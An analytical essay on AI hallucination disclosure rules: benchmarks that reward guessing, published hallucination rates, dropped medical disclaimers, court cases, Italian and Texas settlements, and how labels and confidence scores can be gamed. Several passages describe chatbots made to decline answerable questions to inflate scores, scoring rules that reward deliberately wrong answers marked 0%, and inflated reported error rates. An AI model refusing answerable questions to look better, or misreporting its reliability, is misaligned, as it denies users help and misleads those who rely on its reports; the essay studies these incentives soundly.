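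A confidence signal would probably move few customers from one chatbot to another, but it could still change what firms build, because they would have to estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong. A firm could use those estimates to find its product's weak spots or to hold back the worst answers. Food manufacturers who had to print the trans fat content also had to find out what it was. Nobody has separated the effect of having such information from the effect of fearing lost customers, so how much it would change AI products is a guess.

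Refusing hard questions is the AI counterpart of refusing sick patients. If a firm's published score covers only the questions its chatbot answers, the firm could raise that score by having the chatbot decline questions about rare drugs, tax in small countries or recent court cases. The score would rise without any improvement in the chatbot, and people with unusual problems would lose help that was often correct. As with the surgeons' patients, the biggest losses might fall on the people with the greatest need, such as someone with a rare disease whose doctor has never seen a case.

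The comparison with surgeons isn't exact, because a regulator wants chatbots to decline some questions. A very sick patient may still be better off with a risky operation than with none, but a user who can't check an answer is often better off with no answer than with a wrong one. Declining a question protects the user when the model is probably wrong, but a firm can also protect itself by having the chatbot decline a whole subject whose questions lower its average score. Users see the same refusal in both cases, and an outsider could tell them apart only by finding out whether the system would have answered the declined questions correctly.

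## What AI firms gain and lose by admitting uncertainty

AI firms can have their chatbots decline doubtful questions or mark doubtful answers without a law requiring it. Whether they do depends on how tests score the chatbots, what customers want and who pays when an answer does harm. A disclosure requirement would change only some of these incentives. If it required a label showing only the share of right answers, it could encourage firms to have their chatbots guess more.

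### Tests that reward a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace false answers to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work out an obscure person's birthday from other people's birthdays. Under simplified assumptions, the researchers prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which appear repeatedly in the text.

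Later training could remove many of these errors by teaching the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, blame the remaining errors on benchmarks, the public tests firms use to compare their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining, even when it guesses a birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A firm that keeps the highest-scoring version of its model will tend to keep one that guesses.

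Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth gives partial credit, but may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up information.

Their remedy is to put a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The table applies this to a model that is 60% sure of its answer.

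| Confidence target | Points lost for a wrong answer | Average score for guessing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Guess |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The 2025 paper mistakenly prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but the formula gives 3. The version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), has the right figure and adds an experiment. It tested four models on 4,326 factual questions, with and without a simple check in which the model answered twice, compared its answers and abstained if they disagreed. The table shows results per 100 questions when the instructions didn't mention scoring. The numbers of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

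| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71, 61 | 28, 9 | 43, 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49, 42 | 44, 14 | 5, 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49, 36 | 47, 15 | 2, 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37, 34 | 30, 20 | 7, 14 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from the fourth. Yet a firm that looked only at accuracy, the share of right answers, would reject the check for all four models. If the firm deducted a point for each error, it would adopt the check for all four.

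The experiment supports using penalties more than it supports announcing them. In the table, the models weren't told about a penalty, and the check still improved every score in the last column. When the researchers announced the scoring, the check also slightly raised accuracy with no penalty, but that gain came from a different technique, because they had replaced the abstention step with one that picked the better of the two answers. Announcing the penalty does let a tester see whether a model becomes more careful as the penalty rises. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check and would have done better by declining every question.

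Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state how sure they want a chatbot to be. Benchmarks also explain only part of what firms build, because scores matter to a firm only as far as they help it win customers, staff or investors. OpenAI can accept slightly lower accuracy in exchange for far fewer errors, and did so with GPT-5-mini. The older o4-mini was slightly more accurate on these questions, but it attempted nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong.

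Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent tester of AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that deducts points for wrong answers. The firm argued that tests without such penalties had encouraged models, and the labs training them, to attempt every question. It then added a measure of recalling facts without guessing to its main ranking, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports. *I-CALM* (2026) applies the idea outside benchmarks by putting the rewards and penalties into the instructions for a model already in use. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) distinguishes a model that abstains from one that follows the stated threshold for abstaining. A regulator would need that distinction before accepting frequent refusals as proof of honesty.

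A duty to show a general notice would not change these incentives, because the notice wouldn't affect any score. A reliability label could make matters worse if it gave only the share of questions answered correctly. It would then make o4-mini look better than GPT-5-mini and pass the benchmark's bias on to ordinary buyers. Adding the share answered wrongly would make GPT-5-mini look better.

Unlike abstaining, showing a confidence signal lets a firm admit doubt without losing accuracy points, provided the grader ignores the signal. If a chatbot answers "4 grams" and separately displays 58% confidence, it still gets the point on an ordinary benchmark when 4 grams is right.

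### What the rankings show about customers

Artificial Analysis publishes a hallucination rate, which covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions that the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining or answering in part, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of all its answers are wrong. The table shows each model's autumn 2026 rate beside its overall Artificial Analysis score, which combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and knowledge. The figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the benchmark's own page.

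| Model | Hallucination rate | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 62 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 59 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 60 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 53 (in September, on an earlier scale) |

Astra ranked second overall in mid-November, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Carbon scored two points lower, with less than a fifth of Astra's hallucination rate. Evidently, a firm can build a top-ranked model with either a high or a low hallucination rate. The overall score includes some reward for not answering when unsure, since AA-Omniscience is one of the nine tests, but the other eight results can outweigh it.

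Models that decline to answer when unsure give up some right answers. The published rates and net scores (right answers minus wrong ones) imply that Opus 5.5 gets about 65 of every 100 questions right and 17 wrong, while Carbon gets about 59 right and 5 wrong. Opus gives roughly 20 more answers per 100 questions, but only about a third of those extra answers are right. A programmer who can test a suggestion in seconds might still want them, while someone asking about a drug dose would be better off without them.

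None of this shows what customers reward, because the overall score measures ability rather than sales. Google had released Argon and Carbon only to selected users when Artificial Analysis tested them, so the public couldn't yet choose these cautious models. Prices also differ widely. Astra cost about $4 per task in the tests and Fable 5.2 cost $26.54, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园. The article also describes developers complaining about Astra's erratic behaviour and poor communication, and lists a higher hallucination rate among the model's problems. At least some professional customers therefore look beyond the overall score, though complaints in launch week are poor evidence of what people later buy.

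The trend over the previous year is more informative. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in late 2025, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, cut that by 38 points while ranking first overall. Argon later reached 4%. At OpenAI, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), then rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions in October, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but that probably can't explain a fall from 88% to 4%.

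No law required either firm to make these cuts. That weakens the case for a mandate, because an outsider's published test may have put enough pressure on them. The cuts also lend some support to the idea that a visible error rate changes what firms build. Nobody can tell how much the published rates contributed to the cuts, since there is no comparable group of AI firms whose rates went unpublished, and business customers may have been asking for fewer errors anyway.

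OpenAI treats its hallucination rate as worth advertising. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that the company's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again, within about a day. OpenAI said it was correcting the numbers to give its best estimate of the model's performance. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the accompanying technical document omitted the number of test questions. OpenAI's figure comes from its own test, so it can be far below the 51% that Artificial Analysis measured for the same model. Buyers could not have learned this from the launch post alone.

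### Do users punish a chatbot that admits doubt?

Firms also train chatbots on human ratings of their answers, so chatbots can learn to hedge less if raters dislike hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examined such ratings and found that people were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. Nahar and colleagues' participants likewise preferred wrong answers to refusals.

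Nahar's participants rated a fixed set of responses and had no rival chatbot to switch to, so their ratings don't show whether people who dislike an abstention would leave the product. To find out, a firm would have to vary how often its chatbot declines to answer for different groups of users and count how many in each group still use it months later. Chatbot firms are well placed to run this test but have little reason to publish the result.

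Consumer products will probably lean towards answering, because users notice a refusal at once but may discover a wrong answer weeks later or never. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. That is technically true, but the firm faces users' annoyance at each refusal immediately, while much of the benefit goes to users who never learn that they avoided a wrong answer. By contrast, a company that uses AI to process insurance claims audits the results and can count the errors, so firms that sell mainly to such customers should have more to gain from admitting doubt.

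A general notice doesn't change this calculation, because a firm can post one and still have its AI answer every question. A compulsory confidence signal would help a cautious firm by making its rivals disclose uncertainty too, much as compulsory publication of error rates would help an accurate firm. People would still prefer a confident tone, but a firm could no longer gain customers merely by hiding uncertainty.

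### Warnings that firms dropped

*A Longitudinal Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma et al., 2025) tracked voluntary disclaimers in medical answers, such as a reminder that the AI is no substitute for a doctor. Sharma and colleagues gave successive generations of models 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images (mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin), then searched the responses for disclaimers.

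| Task | Responses with a disclaimer, earliest models | Responses with a disclaimer, 2025 models |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 26.3% (2022) | 0.97% |
| Medical images | 19.6% (2023) | 1.05% |

The count covers only the text of the responses, not any fixed notice that an app shows under the text box. A ChatGPT user in 2025 could therefore have received a medical answer without a disclaimer while a general notice was on the screen.

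It is hard to say whether users lost much. Models improved over those years, and advice to see a doctor has the same weakness as any general notice when it appears on every medical answer. The loss would be more serious if the earlier models had put their disclaimers mainly on doubtful answers, but a count of disclaimers can't show whether they did. The decline does show that a firm's voluntary caution can disappear within three years, without an announcement or a decision that outsiders can examine.

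New York's bill wouldn't have brought back disclaimers on medical answers, because a firm could have complied by putting one line on the screen. To restore them, lawmakers would have to require disclaimers on particular subjects, which firms would then have to detect. If lawmakers wanted warnings on doubtful medical answers, they would have to require a confidence signal.

### When a warning protects the firm

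Firms have a selfish reason to warn users, since a warning may help them in court. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked, found that this was untrue and didn't publish it. Walters sued for defamation, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

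In Walters v. OpenAI, ChatGPT's warnings made it harder to argue that a reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact, and they counted as evidence that OpenAI had been careful. But OpenAI might well have won without them, because the court also gave weight to its efforts to reduce errors and found that Walters had suffered no recoverable damage. The case was also easy to defend because the only reader of the output knew that ChatGPT made mistakes and caught this one.

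By contrast, the company lost in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, which was not the airline's policy. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. The airline had to pay, even though the correct policy was on another page of its website.

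Blanchard and colleagues take the Air Canada ruling as a sign that disclosure gives a company only limited protection. The ruling is weak evidence for that, because Air Canada had a correct page elsewhere on its website, not a warning beside the chatbot. A more important difference from the OpenAI case is that Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares, which a customer had every reason to think the airline knew, while OpenAI had no special knowledge of a lawsuit against a stranger. A one-line notice would probably give less protection to an airline whose chatbot gets its fares wrong than to the maker of a general chatbot that gets a biography wrong.

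In the most common type of case, the AI firm isn't a defendant. A public database cited by Blanchard and colleagues had catalogued 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by 14 May 2026. When lawyers have submitted invented precedents, courts have sanctioned them for failing to check. Those rulings give lawyers a strong reason to verify answers, but they give chatbot developers a much weaker reason to prevent the errors.

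A required notice can weaken a firm's financial reason to improve its model if showing the notice is enough to defeat a legal claim. Suppose, with invented figures, that a better model would prevent 10 million wrong answers a year that each cost the firm an average of 10 cents in legal claims. The improvement would save $1 million, so it would be worth making for $800,000. If the firm could defeat half of those claims by showing the notice, the improvement would save only $500,000 and the firm would no longer have a financial reason to make it. Users would then get as many wrong answers as before and less compensation for them.

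Congress required health warnings on cigarette packets. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the federal law blocked smokers' claims that later advertising should have carried stronger warnings, but it left room for other claims, such as fraud. A state law on AI notices wouldn't block claims under other states' laws, but a federal one could. Legislators can prevent this by stating in the law that displaying the notice is no defence. Firms also keep an incentive to improve if courts follow *Walters* and ask what the firm did to reduce errors as well as whether it warned people.

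Advertising can also undermine the notice. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the company posting the disclaimer also markets the product, and that promoting a tool as reliable encourages people not to check it. The US Federal Trade Commission has acted against such claims, requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 after it marketed its chatbot, without evidence, as the equivalent of a human lawyer.

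A reliability label would bring a firm closer to that kind of liability, because a published figure can be false. A confidence signal would protect the firm mainly when it showed low confidence. If a chatbot gave a wrong dose and marked it as 58% likely to be right, the firm could argue that it had warned the user about that answer. If the mark was 95%, the user would have a stronger complaint, especially if answers with that mark were often wrong. It is uncertain how courts would treat such marks, but the firm would have a reason to make them accurate. It would also be tempted to mark every answer as doubtful, and the main thing stopping it would be that this would irritate users.

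### What three firms promised Italy

The nearest thing to a working mandate is in Italy, whose competition authority also polices unfair treatment of consumers. In June 2025 it opened an investigation into DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, for allegedly failing to warn users about false information, and on 5 January 2026 it announced that it had closed the case (Carlevaro, *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek*). In a statement on 30 April, the Italian Competition Authority (2026) described that settlement and two others, covering the French firm Mistral and Nova AI, a Turkish company's app that gives access to several other firms' chatbots. It found no infringement in any of the three cases, but each firm made binding commitments.

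| Firm | Warnings | Other commitments |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | A permanent line in Italian under the text box, a banner at registration, and another banner on legal, medical and financial questions | Terms of use in Italian, staff training, and technical work to reduce hallucinations |
| Mistral | A line in the chat stating that its chatbot, Le Chat, may make mistakes and that users should check | Clearer terms, easier to find from the login page to the app store, and an Italian website and help centre |
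| Nova AI | A permanent line in the chat | A clear explanation that it passes on other chatbots' answers without combining or processing them |

The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* reports that a firm that breaks its commitments could have its case reopened and be fined up to about $11.6 million. The permanent warnings were in place by the time of the April statement.

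These are mostly general notices, but they improved on what Italians had before. According to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers, DeepSeek had previously shown only a line stating that replies were "for reference only", and not in Italian. The extra banner on sensitive questions goes further by restoring something like the medical disclaimers that models had dropped. Users may take longer to stop noticing it because it appears on only some answers, but it still doesn't help them tell a right answer about paracetamol from a wrong one.

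DeepSeek also promised technical work, which no notice law requires. GALA describes three stages: filtering the pretraining data carefully, then training the model further on specialised questions and answers and with reinforcement learning (which rewards good responses), and finally giving it live access to outside information, prioritising reputable sources. The authority welcomed this as an attempt to address the cause of hallucinations, but accepted that current technology can't eliminate them.

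The promise probably didn't change what DeepSeek built. The company had told the authority during the case that it was already improving its training data and letting the model consult outside sources. All three stages are ordinary practice for a chatbot developer. Neither the authority's statement nor GALA's account mentions a target for the hallucination rate, a starting figure or a test, so DeepSeek could keep its promise with a model that hallucinates as much as before. Running an agreed set of Italian questions before the commitments and again a year later would have shown whether the model had improved.

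The published accounts of the settlements don't report any measurement of their effect on users either, though the settlements created a good opportunity to measure it. The Italian banners reach mainly people in Italy, while technical improvements to DeepSeek's model would reach users everywhere. A researcher with usage records could compare how often Italian and Spanish users opened a source or questioned an answer, before and after the banners appeared. If checking rose in Italy and not in Spain, the banners would be the likely cause. The sensitive-topic banner allows a second comparison, between Italians' medical questions and their questions about cooking. DeepSeek holds the records, and the authority could have made sharing them a condition of closing the case.

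## Which number to require, and how it could be gamed

A law requiring a reliability label has to specify which figure goes on it, and that choice can reverse the ranking of two products. Suppose two models are tested on the same 100 questions. Model A gets 85 right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 3. Model B gets 40 right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 48.

| Metric | Model A | Model B | Better score | What the metric rewards |
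|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions answered correctly | 85% | 40% | A | Guessing whenever the model is unsure |
| Hallucination rate | 80% (12 of 15) | 20% (12 of 60) | B | Abstaining, even on questions the model would get right |
| Errors per answer given | 12% (12 of 97) | 23% (12 of 52) | A | Declining questions that are harder than average |
| Errors per question asked | 12% | 12% | Tie | Declining any question that carries a risk of error |

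Artificial Analysis publishes a hallucination rate, which shows how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer. The rate would make a poor legal requirement on its own, because a firm can lower it by making its model refuse questions it would have answered correctly. If model A withheld 45 of its right answers, its results would be identical to model B's. Its hallucination rate would fall from 80% to 20%, but it would still give 12 wrong answers.

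A firm can also lower its errors per answer given by declining harder questions, just as surgeons improved their results by turning away very sick patients. Model A would lower its rate by declining any question it has less than about an 88% chance of answering correctly, so it would benefit from withholding answers that are 80% likely to be correct. Declining questions can also lower errors per question asked, which falls to zero if a chatbot declines everything.

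On these results, model A is better for anyone who values right answers at all, since both models make the same number of mistakes. Buyers could see that if the label had to show how many answers were right, wrong and declined. The scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, which deducts points for each wrong answer, would also rank A first, whatever the size of the deduction.

The regulator would still have to define abstention. If a chatbot replies "I can't be certain, but it's probably 4 grams", its maker will want to count that as a right answer when 4 grams is correct and as an abstention when it isn't.

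### A perfectly calibrated signal that tells users nothing

Confidence signals have a similar problem. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time can print "80%" on every answer. That label would be perfectly calibrated but as useless as the flat signal in the earlier table.

Something close to this has happened with a real model. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) tested two small open models, Qwen and Jais, on medical exam questions. Both were badly overconfident until Mariya applied a standard correction, which divides a model's internal scores by one fixed number. On the English questions, this cut the calibration error to 0.04 for Jais and 0.07 for Qwen, so a rule based on calibration would favour Jais. But most of Jais's corrected confidence scores fell in a narrow range around 30%, and its discrimination score was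 only 0.60, against 0.73 for Qwen. If Qwen answered only the 20% of questions on which it was most confident, its error rate would fall from 44% to 10%.

A calibration test can penalise an honest system. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an example in which every answer has a different chance of being right, between a third and two thirds. If a system reports these chances exactly, the test compares each reported chance with a single answer, which is either right or wrong, so every report is off by at least a third. A system that reports 50% for every answer gets an error close to zero. Hartline and colleagues prove that, under all the calibration measures known at the time, replacing a system's reported chances with their average never makes its score worse. They propose a new measure without this flaw.

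An older remedy is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 article on weather forecasting. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. Lower is better. The constant label scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

Another chatbot might also be right 80% of the time, but mark half its answers 95% and the other half 65%, with each half right at the marked rate. The first half would have an average Brier score of 0.0475 and the second half 0.2275, so the chatbot's overall score would be 0.1375.

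The constant label scores worse because the score penalizes any gap between the printed probability and the true one. If an answer has probability p of being right and the chatbot prints q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The firm can't change the first term without changing the answer. The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the firm does best by printing the true probability. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". Printing 80% on answers that deserve 95% or 65% adds 0.15² = 0.0225 to each answer's expected score, which is exactly the difference between 0.1375 and 0.16.

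### What the Brier score leaves open

The Brier score mixes the quality of the answers with the quality of the marks. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time and prints "95%" on everything scores 0.0475, far better than 0.1375, although users can't tell from its marks which answers to doubt. A regulator can separate the two by comparing each system's score with the score it would get by printing its overall accuracy on every answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a more detailed method that splits the score into a calibration part and a discrimination part.

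The Brier score alone can also be gamed, because a chatbot that deliberately gave wrong answers and marked them 0% would get a perfect score of zero. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) avoid this when training models by awarding a point for a right answer and then subtracting the Brier penalty. If a system honestly reports its chance p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², which rises with p. The paper shows that not every proper rule can replace the Brier score here. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer honestly marked 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong and marked 0% would earn 0, so the model would do better by being wrong on purpose.

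Rankings can also be gamed. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters, one who thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who thinks it has a 90% chance. If only the better score wins a prize and both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen. By reporting more than 90% instead, the first wins if it does happen, raising their chance of winning, by their own estimate, from 20% to 80%. An official award for the best-scoring chatbot could encourage similar exaggeration, though luck matters less on a test with thousands of questions. Publishing every firm's score without naming a winner would reduce the temptation to exaggerate.

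### How well current models do

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the Brier score to grade the confidence that 15 chatbot models stated in their answers to 200 multiple-choice questions. All 15 models now have successors. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, particular words in famous books, and facts the models had no way to know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The last column below, calculated from the published accuracy, shows roughly what each model would have scored by giving its own average accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

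| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with a constant label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The top two models tied, but Opus 4.6's confidence labels were more informative, while more of Gemini 3.1 Pro's score came from accuracy. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored just as well if it had labeled every answer "69%". Flash-Lite, one of the newer models, would have scored much better with a constant label.

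ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the score for picking one of four options at random and stating 25% confidence. That comparison is too harsh. A model that is right half the time and honestly says so scores 0.25, which is "worse" than random guessing by this standard. Opus 4.1 is one of the five, yet its marks beat the constant label.

Firms already have a way to train for a better score. Damani and colleagues trained a small model with their combined reward. On the kind of question it had trained on, its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training, and it lost almost no accuracy. Discrimination rose from 0.50 to 0.69.

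But a good scoring rule doesn't guarantee that a model's stated confidence will be informative. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to a newer model and found that it improved calibration but not discrimination. The model initially gave nearly every answer one of a few high confidence levels, so it rarely tried a low one during training and had little chance to learn when one was right. On a harder set of maths problems, its accuracy fell by 39.1% but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%. Wang and colleagues got better results by first training the model on examples that covered the whole range of confidence levels.

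### Test questions and everyday questions

Even an honest score applies only to the questions in the test. Damani and colleagues' model had an average calibration error of 0.21 on six other sets of questions, seven times its error on the kind it was trained on. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error was 0.09 on ConfidenceBench, which is in English, but 0.39 on *MSQA* (2026), a set of factual questions from many languages and cultures. Most models tested in *MSQA* were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they gave a confidence above 90%.

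An average can also hide opposite errors. Suppose the chatbot that prints "80%" everywhere is right 95% of the time about geography and 65% of the time about medicines. It would pass an overall calibration test but mislead anyone who asked about a dose. *Zuse* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, reports a milder case. The model was overconfident on exam questions and a Norwegian quiz but underconfident on grammar. The gap between its confidence and accuracy hardly varied across 26 languages when the questions matched, so a regulator shouldn't assume that calibration depends on language.

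A model's accuracy also depends on how people use it. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave leading models from six companies 41 questions about invented financial documents. The models got 83% to 89% right when the folder held only the relevant documents, but 68% to 80% when irrelevant ones were mixed in, as in a real office. OpenAI's model went from joint last to second. The differences between models are small for so few questions, but a label based on the first test would have overstated every model's accuracy in the second.

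Test questions can also leak into a model's training text, so that a high score reflects memory of the answers. ffrench-Constant and colleagues keep their questions private for this reason, and acknowledge that outsiders then can't check individual questions. An auditor could avoid both problems by writing new questions for each audit and publishing them afterwards. Reusing private questions is risky even if the auditor never publishes them, because the firm's servers receive every question the auditor asks.

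Covering more subjects quickly becomes expensive. A test of 1,000 questions measures an accuracy of 88% to within about 2 percentage points either way. Testing 20 subjects in ten languages, with 1,000 questions per subject in each language, would take 200,000 graded answers, and the firm might replace the model a few weeks later. A workable rule would probably cover a few subjects where mistakes can do serious harm, such as health, law and money, and require a new test whenever the firm changes the model. It should also forbid firms from running the test several times and publishing only the best result.

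### Answers with no single truth, and the Texas settlement

Most of these tests use questions with one agreed answer. But when a chatbot writes a page about a contract, someone has to decide what counts as an error. If the page makes 20 claims and one is false, the error rate is 100% per answer and 5% per claim. A firm that reports errors per claim could halve its rate by adding 20 obviously true statements to each such page.

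Grading is uncertain even when the facts are known. Sánchez wrote the documents so that every fact would have a known source, and still found two of the 41 questions defective. Several of the study's conclusions also depended on how strictly the grader matched answers. Sánchez proposes that AI systems attach a "receipt" to each claim, a pointer to the document that supports it. An auditor could then check each claim without judging the whole answer.

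A dispute in Texas shows why such definitions matter. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes hospital patients' conditions for doctors and nurses. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, and at least four major Texas hospitals used its products. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General's office announced a settlement and said its investigation had found the company's figures "likely inaccurate". Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces paid no penalty, denied wrongdoing, stood by its rate, and accused the office of misrepresenting the agreement.

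For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a figure about its AI's output, it must either explain what the figure means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) adds that the company must tell customers about known limitations and potentially harmful uses. Neither account gives a corrected error rate, so hospitals learned that the state doubted the figure but not what the right one was.

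The advertised rate would have been very hard to prove. If it means severe errors per summary, an auditor would have to read about 300,000 summaries without finding one to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000. If it means severe errors per statement, and each summary contains 20 statements, about 15,000 summaries would be enough. The definition of "severe" matters just as much as the choice between summaries and statements, because a firm can lower the rate by classifying more of its errors as minor.

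Texas brought this case under its general ban on deceptive trade practices and didn't need an AI disclosure law. But Pieces was exposed only because it had advertised an error rate. If the law punishes false figures without requiring firms to publish accurate ones, cautious firms might publish nothing, which is another reason to make the figure compulsory.

### Marking everything as doubtful

Because low marks offer some protection from lawsuits, a compulsory confidence signal could push firms towards excessive doubt.

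Weather forecasts offer a parallel. Bickel and Kim, in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared the channel's forecasts with the actual weather at 42 American locations over 14 months and found them biased towards rain, especially in the warmer half of the year. The forecaster Nate Silver, in a passage quoted on Econlib, says that most commercial forecasts share this bias, "probably deliberately", while the government's National Weather Service issues well-calibrated ones. Presumably viewers mind getting wet unexpectedly more than carrying an umbrella they don't need. The motive is to please customers rather than to avoid lawsuits, but in both cases one kind of error hurts the forecaster more than the other.

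The Brier score penalises understated confidence. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time but marks every answer 50% scores 0.25, which is worse than the 0.16 it would get by marking every answer 80%. A rule that punished only overconfidence would miss this. Legislators could also let a firm use a low mark as a defence in court only if an audit had found its marks neither too high nor too low.

### What an auditor would need

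The auditor, not the firm, should choose the questions, keep them secret until after the test, and decide when to ask them. Otherwise a firm could train for the test or wait for a favourable moment.

The auditor should also test the product that customers use, through ordinary accounts, because the same model can perform differently at different settings. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 scored 0.117 with its standard amount of reasoning and 0.141 with less. A firm could submit the setting with more reasoning for testing and give free users the one with less.

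Testing with hidden questions still doesn't show how accurate the marks are on what users really ask. To check that, the firm would have to log each answer with the mark it displayed and let the auditor draw a random sample for experts to grade. If the 95% marks were accurate, a sample of 1,000 answers carrying that mark would rarely contain fewer than 936 right ones, so the audit would usually catch a firm whose "95%" answers were right only 92% of the time. Many of the logged questions would concern health or money, so the auditor would need to work inside the firm's systems or receive the logs with names and other identifying details removed.

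An auditor with access to the model's internal workings could also check whether the model contains a better estimate of its own accuracy than the one the firm shows users. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models contain a well-calibrated internal estimate of their accuracy that is almost unrelated to the confidence they state.

Grading is the main cost of an audit. If the firm used five marks and experts graded 1,000 answers for each, at ten minutes per answer, an audit would take about 830 hours of their time. To spare start-ups this expense, a law could require the full audit only for products with many users. It could accept a smaller sample from the rest, with the wider margin of error printed beside the result.

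## Standard formats set by regulators

New York's bill would have let each firm write its own notice, as long as the notice appeared "clearly and conspicuously". American banks followed much the same rule for years before regulators offered them a standard form, and researchers have compared the results.

### Bank privacy notices

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires banks to send customers a clear and conspicuous notice of what personal information they collect and share. Customers can opt out of some of the sharing. *Lost in the Fine Print* (Hochhauser, 2001) found that 60 of the early notices required the reading ability of a third- or fourth-year college student.

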